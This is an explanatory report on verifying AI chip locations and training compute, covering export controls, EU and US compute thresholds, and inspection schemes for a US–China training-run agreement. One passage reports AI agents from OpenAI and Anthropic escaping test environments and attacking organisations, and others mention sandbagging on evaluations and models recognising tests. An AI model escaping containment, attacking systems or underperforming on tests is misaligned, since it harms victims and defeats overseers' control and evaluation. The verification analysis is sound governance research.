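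A cheater can delay a reply to make the chip look farther away, but has more trouble making it look closer. If the chip is in Shenzhen, a decoy computer in Johor cannot answer for it without the chip's secret key, and forwarding the question to Shenzhen would take too long. The simplest attack is therefore to steal the key. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with physical access to a chip might extract it, and propose recognising chips by small differences in their hardware instead. Their method re-identified up to 100 percent of chips in small tests.

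A check that assumes ordinary internet speeds has another weakness, because a private fibre line is faster and can make a chip seem nearer than it is. Using the physical speed limit for signals in fibre avoids this but makes the circles larger. Even then, a radio link can carry signals faster, at about 300 kilometres per millisecond, which would increase the 1,000 kilometres in the example to 1,500.

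The system would be cheap. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) estimate that the software would cost less than $1 million and the servers between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. They think it could be running in about a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives an estimate of two to four years for a similar system under a treaty. The longer estimate seems more realistic when the chip's owner is a state with skilled engineers.

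On 30 November, Nvidia announced that cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips must install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can confirm a chip's identity and location for American inspectors. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software covers more than 100,000 chips so far, a tiny part of the world's stock.

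### Fake servers and missing chips

Measuring signal delay can locate a chip only if the chip is connected to a network. Smugglers often divert chips in transit, before anyone has connected them, so the first sign of trouble may be that a chip never responds to a location check, and someone then has to investigate in person.

Inspection visits can also fail. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. Avellar and Grunewald write that the group allegedly filled a site with dummy servers with copied labels and serial numbers when the real ones had already left. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. An inspector would have discovered the deception by having the machines run a signed calculation.

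Avellar and Grunewald also suggest asking owners to send randomly chosen chips to a nearby American embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. Suppose a company claims to hold 10,000 chips but has secretly sold 1,000. If BIS asks for 30 at random, the chance that none of the sold chips is among them is 0.9³⁰, or about 4 percent. The company would almost certainly be unable to supply every chip requested, unless it could produce a convincing fake, and it could hardly bring the sold chips back from China before the deadline.

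None of these methods shows what a chip is being used for. A chip that responds promptly from Johor may be training a model for a company in Beijing, an arrangement the November rule restricts. To detect that, BIS needs to know who is renting the chip. The checks also cover only participating chips, and Huawei's chips do not participate. Under an agreement between the United States and China, signal delay could help confirm that declared chips were where their owners said, but it could not find hidden clusters or measure the size of a training run.

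### China's complaint against Nvidia

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" security risks in the H20, a weaker chip that the United States had recently cleared for sale. The regulator mentioned American lawmakers' demands for tracking features. It also said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature.

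Nvidia replied that its chips had no "kill switches" or backdoors and argued that building them in would be a bad idea. China published no evidence of a hidden feature in the H20, and it had a commercial reason to complain because it wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips. But the worry about future chips was reasonable, because Senator Tom Cotton had introduced the Chip Security Act in May and the White House had recommended exploring location checks earlier in July.

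Supporters of location checks correctly answer that measuring a signal's delay does not require a shutdown switch or access to the chip's data, but some of them also want to add a shutdown switch. IAPS suggests that regulators could later disable or slow chips in forbidden places, and Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes chips that stop working unless a foreign authority keeps renewing their permission. A Chinese buyer who accepts a software update for location checks cannot easily be sure that it won't also be used to shut the chip down.

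Chinese suspicion of American chips has continued since the H20. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* reports that Chinese officials feared hidden vulnerabilities in the H200 because the chips had to pass through the United States for the tariff. An American security test during that stop would presumably reassure American officials more than Chinese officials.

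A check that one side designs, installs and updates is therefore unlikely to satisfy the other, even if it does only what its makers claim. The United States would probably react the same way to Huawei chips that reported to servers run from Beijing. American and Soviet inspectors partly avoided this problem because they used detectors that both sides could examine and then took them away, whereas a location check stays inside the chip for years. To make one acceptable, each side would need to inspect the design and the code, test randomly chosen chips and approve every update. Joint control of the landmark servers would also help. These arrangements would be much harder to set up than Nvidia's software for its own customers, and the designers would also have to prove that the factory had built the approved design.

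### Leverage for a deal, or two separate supply chains

Some researchers see export controls as a first step towards an international agreement. Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The states that make the best chips would supply them only to members that accept safeguards, including location checks. The Iran nuclear deal similarly offered relief from sanctions in return for inspections. Avellar and Grunewald add that methods tested on exports could later be used to monitor an international agreement.

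Others argue that the controls undermine such an agreement because China, unable to rely on American chips, will build its own supply chain. The checks that Nvidia or TSMC could install will then cover a shrinking share of the chips China uses. Huang has made a commercial version of this argument for years. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) quotes him calling it a disservice to the United States to give up the Chinese market. He had billions of dollars of sales at stake, but he may still be right about the effect on China.

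*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the hardware a treaty would need most, such as secure meters for counting a chip's operations, is also the least developed. Designing it might take 18 months to four years, and spreading it widely enough might take another four. Work that began now would finish between 2032 and 2034, and by then far more of the world's advanced chips may come from factories outside American influence.

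China's handling of the H200 is evidence against the strongest claims about leverage. Beijing held back hundreds of thousands of chips that the United States was willing to sell, so it might not open its data centres to inspectors to get more of them. Blackwell chips or ASML's best machines would be more tempting, but they would also give China more of the computing power the controls are meant to deny it, and the bills in Congress would make them harder to offer.

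It is less clear that the controls caused China's push for independence. China adopted targets for making its own chips in 2015, seven years before the first AI chip controls. The push would probably have continued even with free access to Nvidia's products, though more slowly, because Chinese companies preferred Nvidia's chips when they could get them. Controls on chipmaking machines, by contrast, slow the growth of a separate Chinese supply chain. This gives anyone who wants a monitored agreement later a reason to favor strict limits on machines and looser limits on chips that come with acceptable checks. Washington came close to this policy on chips in 2026, but it asked for a tariff and customer screening and did not seek any Chinese commitment on AI.

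The November rule has a similar drawback. When a Chinese company rents chips in Malaysia, it leaves records with an operator that the United States can question, and the United States can cut off the supply of new chips. If the company moves to Huawei chips in China, the United States loses both the source of information and the leverage. The company will have less computing power for a while, which is the purpose of the rule, but American officials will know less about how it uses what remains.

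Smuggling would also complicate any later agreement. A treaty on compute would probably begin with each country declaring the chips it has. An honest Chinese declaration would include tens or hundreds of thousands of smuggled chips, whose serial numbers could lead American prosecutors to the people who supplied them. China would therefore have a reason to leave those chips out. The United States could remove that reason by promising not to prosecute anyone on the basis of a declared chip, but it would then have to forgive some of the smugglers it is now trying to catch.

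## Training-compute thresholds in European and American law

The European Union, California and New York each set a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a developer takes on legal duties. The US federal government had one from 2023 to 2025. These rules allow large training runs but require developers to disclose information about their largest models, so they could be a starting point for transparency between states.

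### Estimating the size of a training run

The compute for a typical language model depends on how many weights, or parameters, it has and how many tokens (words or pieces of words) its developer trains it on. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the standard estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

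Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The Austrian regulator puts the training compute of Meta's Llama 3 405B, released in 2024, at roughly 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, according to Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*. This is above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and below the American threshold of 10²⁶.

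Developers can also estimate the total from how many chips they used, how long the chips ran and how fast they ran in practice. An H100 has a top speed of about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. At half that speed, 10,000 of them would need 84 days to train the example model. The two methods should give similar totals, so an inspector could use one to check the other.

The European Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30 percent. A developer that honestly reports 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP may have used almost 1.2 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold. Developers must also add compute that the formula leaves out, such as later training and the generation of private training data, including data they discard. They need not count safety tests or failed experiments.

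### What developers must report

| Law | Threshold | What developers report | Who receives it | Military systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, enforceable since August 2026 | 10²⁵ FLOP | Estimated compute, serious incidents | European Commission | Exempt if exclusively military |
| US order of 2023, revoked in January 2025 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Training plans, security measures, test results, large clusters | Commerce Department | Government systems left to a separate memorandum |
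| California, since January 2026 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Safety plans, model reports, serious incidents within 15 days | The public, and the state's emergency office for incidents | State law cannot bind federal forces |
| New York, from January 2027 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Similar to California, but incidents within 72 hours | The public, and the state's financial regulator for incidents | State law cannot bind federal forces |

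European law requires developers to disclose the most about compute. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a developer must notify the Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers often know this before training starts, because they have to reserve the chips. The law then presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk", and its developer must test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The developer can argue that the model is not among the most advanced, and the Commission can impose the same duties on developers of smaller models that are. Developers of smaller general-purpose models also have to document their compute and energy use and show the records on request, although some open-source models are exempt, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

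The military exemption, quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, covers AI systems used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes. A defence ministry that trains a model only for its own use does not have to tell the Commission anything, but a company that sells a model to the public must still report it even if an army also uses it.

Unlike the European law, President Biden's 2023 order told companies to report the location and capacity of any cluster able to perform more than 10²⁰ operations a second, which at full speed would reach 10²⁶ operations in under twelve days. It also set a lower threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order before the Commerce Department had finished its rules for regular reporting. Ansari argues that the order still showed that governments can administer this kind of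 reporting, though nobody tested whether companies would report accurately if they had reason to lie.

California places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must send the state regular summaries of catastrophic risks from models they use internally, so the law covers some systems that the public never sees. California and New York use a compute threshold to determine which developers must report on safety, but neither state requires developers to disclose how much compute they used.

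### The Commission's inspection powers

Developers' duties under European law began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The Commission can now demand information, evaluate a model, order changes to it or take it off the European market. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The rules for evaluations go further than any arms control inspection described so far. Under New START, American inspectors counted covered objects on the front of a missile. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows inspectors to ask for a model's weights, its source code, access to the machines that run it, and whatever access the company's own employees have. They can also make the company switch off logging so that it cannot see what they tested. In an emergency,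 the Commission can block a model's release before opening a formal case.

So far the Commission has used only its milder powers. It describes informal talks with companies as its "first tool of choice" in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. In late August it sent its first binding requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes one set of requests about security, outside evaluation and monitoring, and another sent to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The Arabic news site Arab48 reports that Chinese companies were among the recipients.

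In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had escaped their test environments. OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's Claude had attacked three organisations. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* reports that the replies arrived on 24 November. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, the Commission plans to open formal proceedings in December or January.

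The companies may have a defence, because the AI Act exempts research and testing before a model's release. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who replied that the Act applies once a model leaves the test environment and affects the European market. On that reading, the Commission could act only after a test had gone wrong. The courts may have to choose between this reading and a stricter one, which is possible because the law requires developers to assess risks that arise during development and the Commission treats a model's life cycle as beginning with its main training run.

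Public accounts of these requests do not mention any compute estimates. Ansari points out that neither the EU nor the United States can independently check the figures that developers report. Even with access to the weights, an inspector could count the 400 billion parameters in the example but not determine the number of training tokens. If the developer claimed 4 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion, the estimate would fall to 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the European threshold. Chip records would reveal the false claim, because they would show 10,000 chips running for about 84 days, when the smaller run should have taken about 22. The Commission could ask for those records, but it would need people to go through them. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July.

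### Whether compute is a good guide to danger

Even an accurate compute figure may be a weak indicator of how dangerous a model is. Lawmakers chose these thresholds in 2023, when the most capable models were generally those with the largest training runs. Developers have since found several ways to get more capability from the same training compute.

Better algorithms are one reason a fixed compute threshold becomes outdated. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. If that continued, a developer could match the example model with less than 10²⁵ FLOP after about 15 months. As budgets grow, ordinary models also exceed the threshold. It can therefore become too strict for some models and too loose for others at the same time.

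Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training reinforces the behaviour that succeeds, has also weakened the link. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its capability index rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. The change roughly coincided with developers' turn to reinforcement learning and to models that reason at length. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from work done after the initial training on text. The European and Californian laws count the compute used for reinforcement learning, but the model generates much of its own practice material, so an inspector cannot estimate the total from the model's size and its original training data.

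None of the thresholds counts the compute used for inference, although a model can often solve harder problems if it reasons for longer. A million tokens of reasoning would take the example model about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the compute used to train it would be enough for 45 million attempts of that length. A regulator who knew only the size of the training run would not know whether the company was running ten copies of the model or a hundred thousand.

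A developer can also train a small model on the answers of a stronger one, a method called distillation. Suppose the example model generates a trillion tokens, which takes 8 × 10²³ FLOP, and a model with 20 billion parameters trains on those and nine trillion others, which takes another 1.2 × 10²⁴. The total is a fifth of the European threshold. Under the guidelines, this total excludes the 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP used to train the stronger model, even though the small model may have inherited many of the stronger model's skills. Similarly, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, or 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in this example.

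On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, and many used far less, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家. The disclosure is new evidence of the gap between compute and capability. Kaplan was responding to an OpenAI proposal to limit pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

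Most of a leading developer's new models therefore fall below the threshold in the American laws. If Anthropic has trained one model above 10²⁶ FLOP, it is still a "frontier developer" under California law and has to publish a safety plan. But it would not have to report on each smaller model it releases. Models below 10²⁶ FLOP may still be above the European threshold, and Kaplan's statement does not show how many are.

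### The case for a cheap filter

The European Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy" but the most suitable one available. A developer can estimate it before training begins, when there is no model to test. A single compute threshold also spares most universities and small companies from detailed assessments. Mistakes are fairly easy to correct, because a developer can contest the presumption of risk and the Commission can designate a dangerous model that falls below the threshold.

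This is a good argument for using compute to decide which models to look at first. It is a weaker argument for a treaty that caps training compute, because a state could build something dangerous within the limit. The argument also depends on the Commission finding the models below the threshold, which takes more staff and better tests than collecting notifications.

The simplest remedy is to revise the threshold regularly. The law already requires the Commission to do this when necessary, but the threshold was still 10²⁵ in the July 2026 text of the European Commission's *Article 51*. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise it to 10²⁶ and review it periodically. Raising it would have reduced paperwork for models that are no longer near the frontier. After Kaplan's disclosure, this looks like a poor choice, since it would also remove the presumption of risk from most of the Claude models released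 in 2026. Lowering the threshold would cover more efficient models but also require many more reports about harmless ones.

Another remedy is to regulate companies instead of models. California's revenue test partly does this. A rule based only on a company's size would cover its distilled models, its internal systems and its use of inference, however little compute each model took to train. Revenue is a poor measure for a new company with billions in investment and few customers, so spending on AI research might work better. Neither measure would work for a government laboratory that has no revenue and keeps its budget secret.

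Thresholds based on tested capability measure danger most directly. A regulator could require safeguards for any model that can, for example, break into a well-defended network without help. But someone has to build the model before it can be tested, and a developer may train or prompt it to do badly on the test. Kaplan also warned that models increasingly recognise when someone is evaluating them, which makes good behaviour in a test harder to interpret. The most sensible approach seems to be to use compute to decide which developers must report before training, and tests to decide what safeguards a finished model needs.

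### Exchanging reports between states

Rival governments could adopt parts of these laws fairly easily. The European guidelines already answer questions that treaty negotiators would face, such as whether discarded training data counts and how much error to accept. The 2023 American order offers a model for declaring large clusters. The United States and China could start by exchanging yearly lists of training runs above an agreed size, without inspections.

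The US federal government would first have to resume collecting the information. China makes companies file public AI services with its internet regulator, mainly to control their content. Both countries would need new domestic rules before they had comparable figures to exchange.

European inspection powers would be much harder to reproduce. Foreign companies answer the Commission because they want to sell in Europe, and it can fine them or remove their products. But Bloomberg notes that formal cases against OpenAI and Anthropic could worsen relations with the United States, where Trump accuses the EU of using its technology laws against American companies. The United States and China have less reason to accept such powers from each other. An American inspector who had the same access to a Chinese model as the developer's employees, with the logs switched off, could copy the weights as well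 as test the model.

The exemption for military systems would matter more between rivals than it does in Europe, because each side would most want to know about the models the other trains in secret for its army. An information exchange limited to commercial models could still be useful, since companies carry out most of the largest known training runs and neither government would have to reveal a military site to take part.

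## A proposed rule that large training runs be declared and inspected

If the United States and China exchanged reports on their training runs, each would need a way to check that the other was not lying. Daley (2026) describes such an agreement in *Proving the Negative* to work out what checking it would involve.

### The terms of the agreement

The United States and China would each have to announce any training run above a set size before it began, and let monitors follow it. Neither would have to cap the size of its models, so a large run would break the agreement only if a government hid it or kept the monitors out.

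Under the rule, each country would learn what the other was about to build. Daley thinks both might want this if they expect to keep developing AI, doubt that a short lead would last, and would find it costly to respond to a surprise in a hurry. These conditions may not hold, and Daley does not try to show that they do.

Each government would pass laws requiring AI companies, cloud providers and operators of large clusters to keep records that nobody could alter without leaving a trace. A jointly controlled technical secretariat would compare these records with lists of chips. If they did not match, it would ask for managed access, in which inspectors enter a site but the host restricts what they see. The governments would agree in advance on what counts as a serious breach and how to respond, for instance with closer inspections or the loss of market access. Other countries that host large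 numbers of chips would have to cooperate, since a company could otherwise train its model abroad.

The secretariat would have to work fast. Suppose the two countries set the threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP, the level in European law, and a company has 10,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second. Assume that they achieve 40 percent of that speed in practice. In 30 days, or about 2.6 million seconds, the cluster performs

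10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2.6 million ≈ 10²⁵ FLOP

A secretariat that reviewed its records once a month might discover the run only on the day it finished. By then the company might already have copied the model to other sites. Daley points out that discovery at this stage provides information but no warning, and therefore wants monitoring throughout each run. Weekly reviews would expose a run of this size when it was about a quarter complete.

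### Four things to establish

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the problem into two parts: checking the computing that a party has declared, and making sure that it has not left anything large undeclared. Each part contains two claims, so a government would need to establish four things about its rival:

- The declared computing was what the rival said it was. A job listed as answering customers' questions, for example, was not really training.
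- The declared computing followed the rules.
- The rival's known data centres did no other large jobs.
- The rival has no hidden data centres, or scattered groups of chips, that could together carry out a large job.

Daley's agreement makes the second of these fairly easy to check, because a declared run is legal whatever its size. The second would be much harder to check under a treaty that required every model to pass a safety test.

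A cheat needs to defeat only one check. If the chances of catching a lie about these claims were 95, 90, 80 and 30 percent, a sensible cheat would choose the last and build a hidden data centre. Spending money to raise the 95 percent to 99 would not stop it. A state could also cheat a little in several places, so Baker and colleagues suggest setting the limit for each check well below the agreement's limit, perhaps at half.

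The proposal applies only to large-scale computing, which it defines as thousands of advanced chips working for several months. Most of its methods would miss smaller jobs.

### Six layers of checks

Baker and colleagues found more than 20 ways to check these four claims and sorted the methods into six groups, which they call layers. Any one layer, if complete, could in principle establish all four claims, so using several would provide backups.

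| Layer | Main strength | Main weakness | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | The chip can report exactly what code and data it used | The chip may have flaws, or a maker the other side distrusts | Basic versions exist, but a skilled state could probably defeat them |
| Network taps | Both sides can inspect them, and some fit existing chips | Seeing all the traffic requires redesigned hardware | Needs development and testing |
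| Analog sensors, with partial re-running of the work | Simple sensors that fit existing chips | Imprecise, and needs a computer both sides trust | The sensors are simple, but parts of the analysis remain unsolved |
| Whistleblowers | Cheap, and can expose any kind of violation | A small, loyal team may stay silent | Could start soon |
| Interviews with staff | Cheap, and does not depend on anyone volunteering | People may lie well | Could start soon |
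| National intelligence | May work without the rival's cooperation | Other countries cannot easily check the evidence | Already in use |

The security features start with secure boot, which makes a chip run only approved system software. That software could record which code and data produced each model, then sign the record with a key stored in the chip. Outside sensors provide only indirect evidence of this information.

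However, researchers have often broken security features of this kind. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 across its own and AMD's versions. Engineers usually cannot fix a hardware flaw after manufacture, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Network taps avoid some of this because they are separate devices. They copy a random sample of the data passing between servers or chips, and analysts look for traffic that the declared work cannot explain. Both governments could examine the taps' design, and their parts could be much simpler than an AI chip. But manufacturers often build the fastest links into the same package as the chip, where a tap cannot reach them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) still lists taps for traffic inside a data centre as future work.

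The same paper shows how hard it is to seal a cluster completely. An operator could send information out by choosing when machines appear to fail. A cluster of 200,000 chips would have about 96 real failures a day, enough to disguise a message of roughly 1,000 bits. That is far too small to hold a model but could hold a short answer from a secret job.

Analog sensors measure properties such as power use and temperature from outside the chip. One meter per server rack gives rough measurements, while one per chip would be more accurate but would require making and installing millions of meters.

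Whistleblowing and interviews work better when more people know about a project. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta named 529 to Llama 3, and Google DeepMind named 1,254 to Gemini. These lists leave out most of the people who build data centres, supply parts and approve payments.

A government that wanted to hide a project could watch its employees' homes and computers, so an anonymous website would not be enough for them to report it safely. Baker and colleagues propose that the company send its relevant staff, one after another, to an office that the verifying side guards. Every visit would last the same time, so the employer could not tell who had talked. Each employee would read the parts of the company's declaration that concerned their own work and say whether they were true. A programme could also offer rewards or asylum. The verifiers would also interview people who had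 not volunteered anything and look for conflicting answers.

AI may weaken these methods as it takes over more of the research, because fewer people will then know what a company is doing. Someone still has to build the data centre and replace broken parts, but a maintenance worker may not know what the chips are computing.

Baker and colleagues call the six layers largely independent, but the three that rely on people seem less so. A state that can keep 100 trusted engineers loyal and isolated may defeat whistleblower programmes, interviews and foreign spies at once. If each of these methods had a 50 percent chance of exposing a project, at least one would succeed 88 percent of the time if they were independent, but only 50 percent of the time if they always failed together. Adding a sensor or a network tap may therefore help more than adding another way to question the same staff.

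### Balancing a compute account

Checking the third claim, that known data centres ran no other large jobs, requires accounts like the IAEA's for nuclear material. Verifiers subtract the declared work from the computing a cluster could have done to find how much is unaccounted for.

The cluster provides 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. At 40 percent of full speed, each chip-hour yields about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. If the company's declared work accounts for 6.5 million of those hours, the other 0.7 million, about a tenth of the total, could have produced 10²⁴ FLOP.

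That is below the threshold of 10²⁵, so an unexplained tenth in one month would not prove a violation. But ten months of it, or one month of it at each of ten such clusters that could work together, would be enough for a run at the threshold.

The result depends heavily on the figure of 40 percent, which the verifiers cannot measure directly. Baker and colleagues note that a chip may achieve anything from less than 1 percent to about 90 percent of its full speed, depending on the job and the software. Suppose the company has secretly improved its software and achieves 50 percent. It declares 10²⁵ FLOP of real work, and the verifiers, still assuming 40 percent, conclude that this occupied the whole cluster for the month. The work actually took four-fifths of that time, and the company used the rest for a secret job of 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which the verifiers' calculation does not reveal.

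The verifiers could protect themselves by assuming that every company achieves 50 percent. An honest company that achieved only 40 percent would then seem to have left a fifth of its chip-hours unaccounted for. Baker and colleagues suggest helping such companies run their chips more efficiently, and perhaps paying them for the effort. This might be acceptable between allies, but American engineers are unlikely to help a Chinese laboratory get more from its chips.

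A different method uses power readings to estimate how many operations the chips actually performed. The difficulty is that chips often repeat calculations during training, because this can be more efficient than storing the results. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, gives the example of a run that needs 10²⁵ FLOP but in which the chips perform 1.5 × 10²⁵. A company could falsely claim to have repeated its calculations and use the extra operations for something else.

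The verifiers could also check whether power use matches the pattern expected from the declared job. Scher and Thiergart suggest that an inspector watch the code and the power meter together once, to learn the pattern of an approved job, and afterwards watch only the meter. Researchers have begun to measure how well such patterns identify a job, though a determined state could try to imitate an approved pattern.

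It may be easier to prove that some chips could not have taken part in a large run. Training requires thousands of chips to constantly exchange corrections to the model's weights, while chips used to answer questions need to exchange only text with the outside world. Scher and Thiergart therefore propose dividing a data centre into groups of about 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to everything else. Inspectors could check the cables and install cameras without reading any code. At 40 percent of full speed, such an isolated group would need more than six years to perform 10²⁵ FLOP.

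The verifiers could then ignore these chips and concentrate on the rest. But the slow connections would hinder services that handle images or video. Researchers are also finding ways to train models with less communication, so a limit that works now might not work in a few years.

A small error in the account will matter more as training methods improve. After two years of improvement at the rate Epoch AI's researchers estimated, the missing tenth of the cluster could train a model nearly as capable as any the whole cluster could have trained at the start. The governments would have to keep lowering the threshold and reducing the error.

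### Re-running part of the work

Accounting for all of a company's chip time gives little assurance if the declared work never happened. The company might declare a long scientific simulation that it never ran and use the chips to train a secret model.

The best-known way to check a declared training run comes from a 2023 proposal by Yonadav Shavit and related work on proving how a model was trained. The company keeps a transcript of each training run, including its code, its data and copies of the weights saved at regular intervals. The verifiers pick some of these intervals at random. For each one, they repeat the training on their own computers from the copy saved at the start and check whether they get the next saved copy.

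Verifiers do not need to repeat much of the training run. If a transcript has 1,000 intervals and the company has faked 50, a random sample of 60 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one fake. Rerunning that sample would use only 6 percent of the original compute.

A more careful cheat would join pieces of several real runs into one transcript, so that only the joins were false. If there were one false join in 1,000 intervals, checking the same sample would catch it just 6 percent of the time. Verifiers would also have to run tests that take little compute on every interval, such as looking for sudden jumps in the weights.

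Inspectors also have to stop a company from inventing a transcript that passes the tests without doing the training. One safeguard is to have the run start from random weights and use its data in a random order, with some proof that the company chose neither, because it is hard to prepare a false result in advance without knowing the order. But Baker and colleagues acknowledge that this does not work when a model generates its own data during training, as it often does in reinforcement learning. They suggest checking how the model produced the data, but nobody has shown that this would stop a capable state.

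Honest runs can fail to match too, because chips may add numbers in a different order and round them slightly differently. For inference, engineers can remove these differences by using whole-number arithmetic and recording every random choice. For training, the verifiers would probably have to allow small differences and decide how large a difference is suspicious.

Re-running inference also requires the company to keep a sample of its users' questions, which might include medical records or classified documents. The company could store the sample for only a few days, or let large customers store their own questions, but a ministry that uses AI for intelligence work may refuse both.

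### Checking a model without seeing it

A transcript contains the weights, data and training methods, which are what a developer most wants to keep from a rival. The verifiers therefore need a way to test the transcript without being able to read it.

Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, combine a cryptographic commitment with a neutral data centre. A commitment is a short string calculated from a file. Nobody can work out the file from the string, but any change to the file would produce a different string. The check would run as follows:

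1. While the chips are working, approved equipment calculates commitments for the code, data and weights in use, and gives them to the other side.
2. Later, the company sends the encrypted files to a data centre that both countries helped to build and guard.
3. A computer there calculates the strings again. If they match, the files are the ones the company used.
4. The computer carries out the agreed test, for example by re-running some intervals of training.
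5. It releases the answer "pass" or "fail", and both countries see the computer's memory wiped.

The approved equipment has to calculate the strings, because a company that calculated them itself could submit files from a harmless model while its chips trained a different one. Harack and colleagues consider using either the security features inside the chips or new hardware that covers all the traffic on the network. Ideally an operator would have both, since anyone cheating would then have to defeat two unrelated systems.

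Baker and colleagues describe how two countries could share a building they both distrust. The verifying country would supply, guard and operate the computers so that it could trust their results. The inspected country would control the space around the computers, block radio signals and search everyone who left, so that it could be sure how much information got out.

A rigged test could still leak secrets through its answers, for example by returning "pass" whenever some part of the code has a certain feature. But each answer carries only one bit, so a thousand checks would reveal at most 1,000 bits, while a model with 400 billion 16-bit parameters contains 6.4 trillion. That is far too little to steal the model, but enough to learn a few valuable facts about it, so both sides would want to examine the test program in advance.

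Britain's AI Security Institute has used security features in existing chips to run confidential safety tests with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined. The pilot shows that the basic idea works between partners, but it is little evidence that the equipment would withstand a state prepared to spend billions of dollars on breaking it.

### Looking for hidden data centres

None of these devices helps with a site that the verifiers do not know about. To find such a site, the verifiers can look for the building or the chips.

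Production records give a rough upper limit on how many chips a country could be hiding. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace most of the chips whose owners are not yet known, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. At the speed in the example, a million chips would perform 10²⁵ FLOP in seven hours, so the limit by itself does little to rule out a hidden training run of that size. A single site with that many chips would be very hard to hide, but a state could spread them across many sites.

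Scher and Thiergart argue that verifiers should track chips rather than buildings. A site with 5,000 H100s needs about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. About 500 data centres worldwide already have more than 10 megawatts, most of them for ordinary computing, and a state could put AI chips in one without changing how it looks. Twenty sites of 5,000 chips could match a cluster of 100,000. A government could easily afford this even if spreading out the work made it 30 percent more expensive.

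Fewer than 20 factories make these chips. Inspectors would record each new chip as it left the factory, then check random samples of the recorded chips until their owners destroyed them. For chips already in use, each country would compare the other's declaration with sales records and intelligence, but a chip missing from the first declaration might never appear in the records.

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines a hidden undersea cluster equivalent to 100,000 H100s. Existing undersea cables could supply the 150 to 200 megawatts it would need, and the sea would cool it. Satellites would probably not detect the heat unless the water was shallow and calm. Underwater microphones might do slightly better, but the sounds they picked up could be hard to identify.

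Repairs would be the main obstacle. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, unexpected failures interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. At the same failure rate per chip, work on a cluster of 100,000 would be interrupted about every half hour, and technicians could not just walk in and reconnect a cable. The builder would have to install a lot of spare equipment instead.

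Building an undersea data centre would also attract attention. Only about 14 to 17 countries can build full-size submarines, and so have shipyards that could make large pressure hulls. Perhaps 20 to 30 ships can lay the power cables, and commercial ships normally broadcast their positions. Teague and colleagues conclude that a cheat would more likely build underground or disguise a site on land as another kind of industrial facility. Verifiers could not ignore the sea, since China has commercial data centres there, but underground and disguised sites would be better places to look first.

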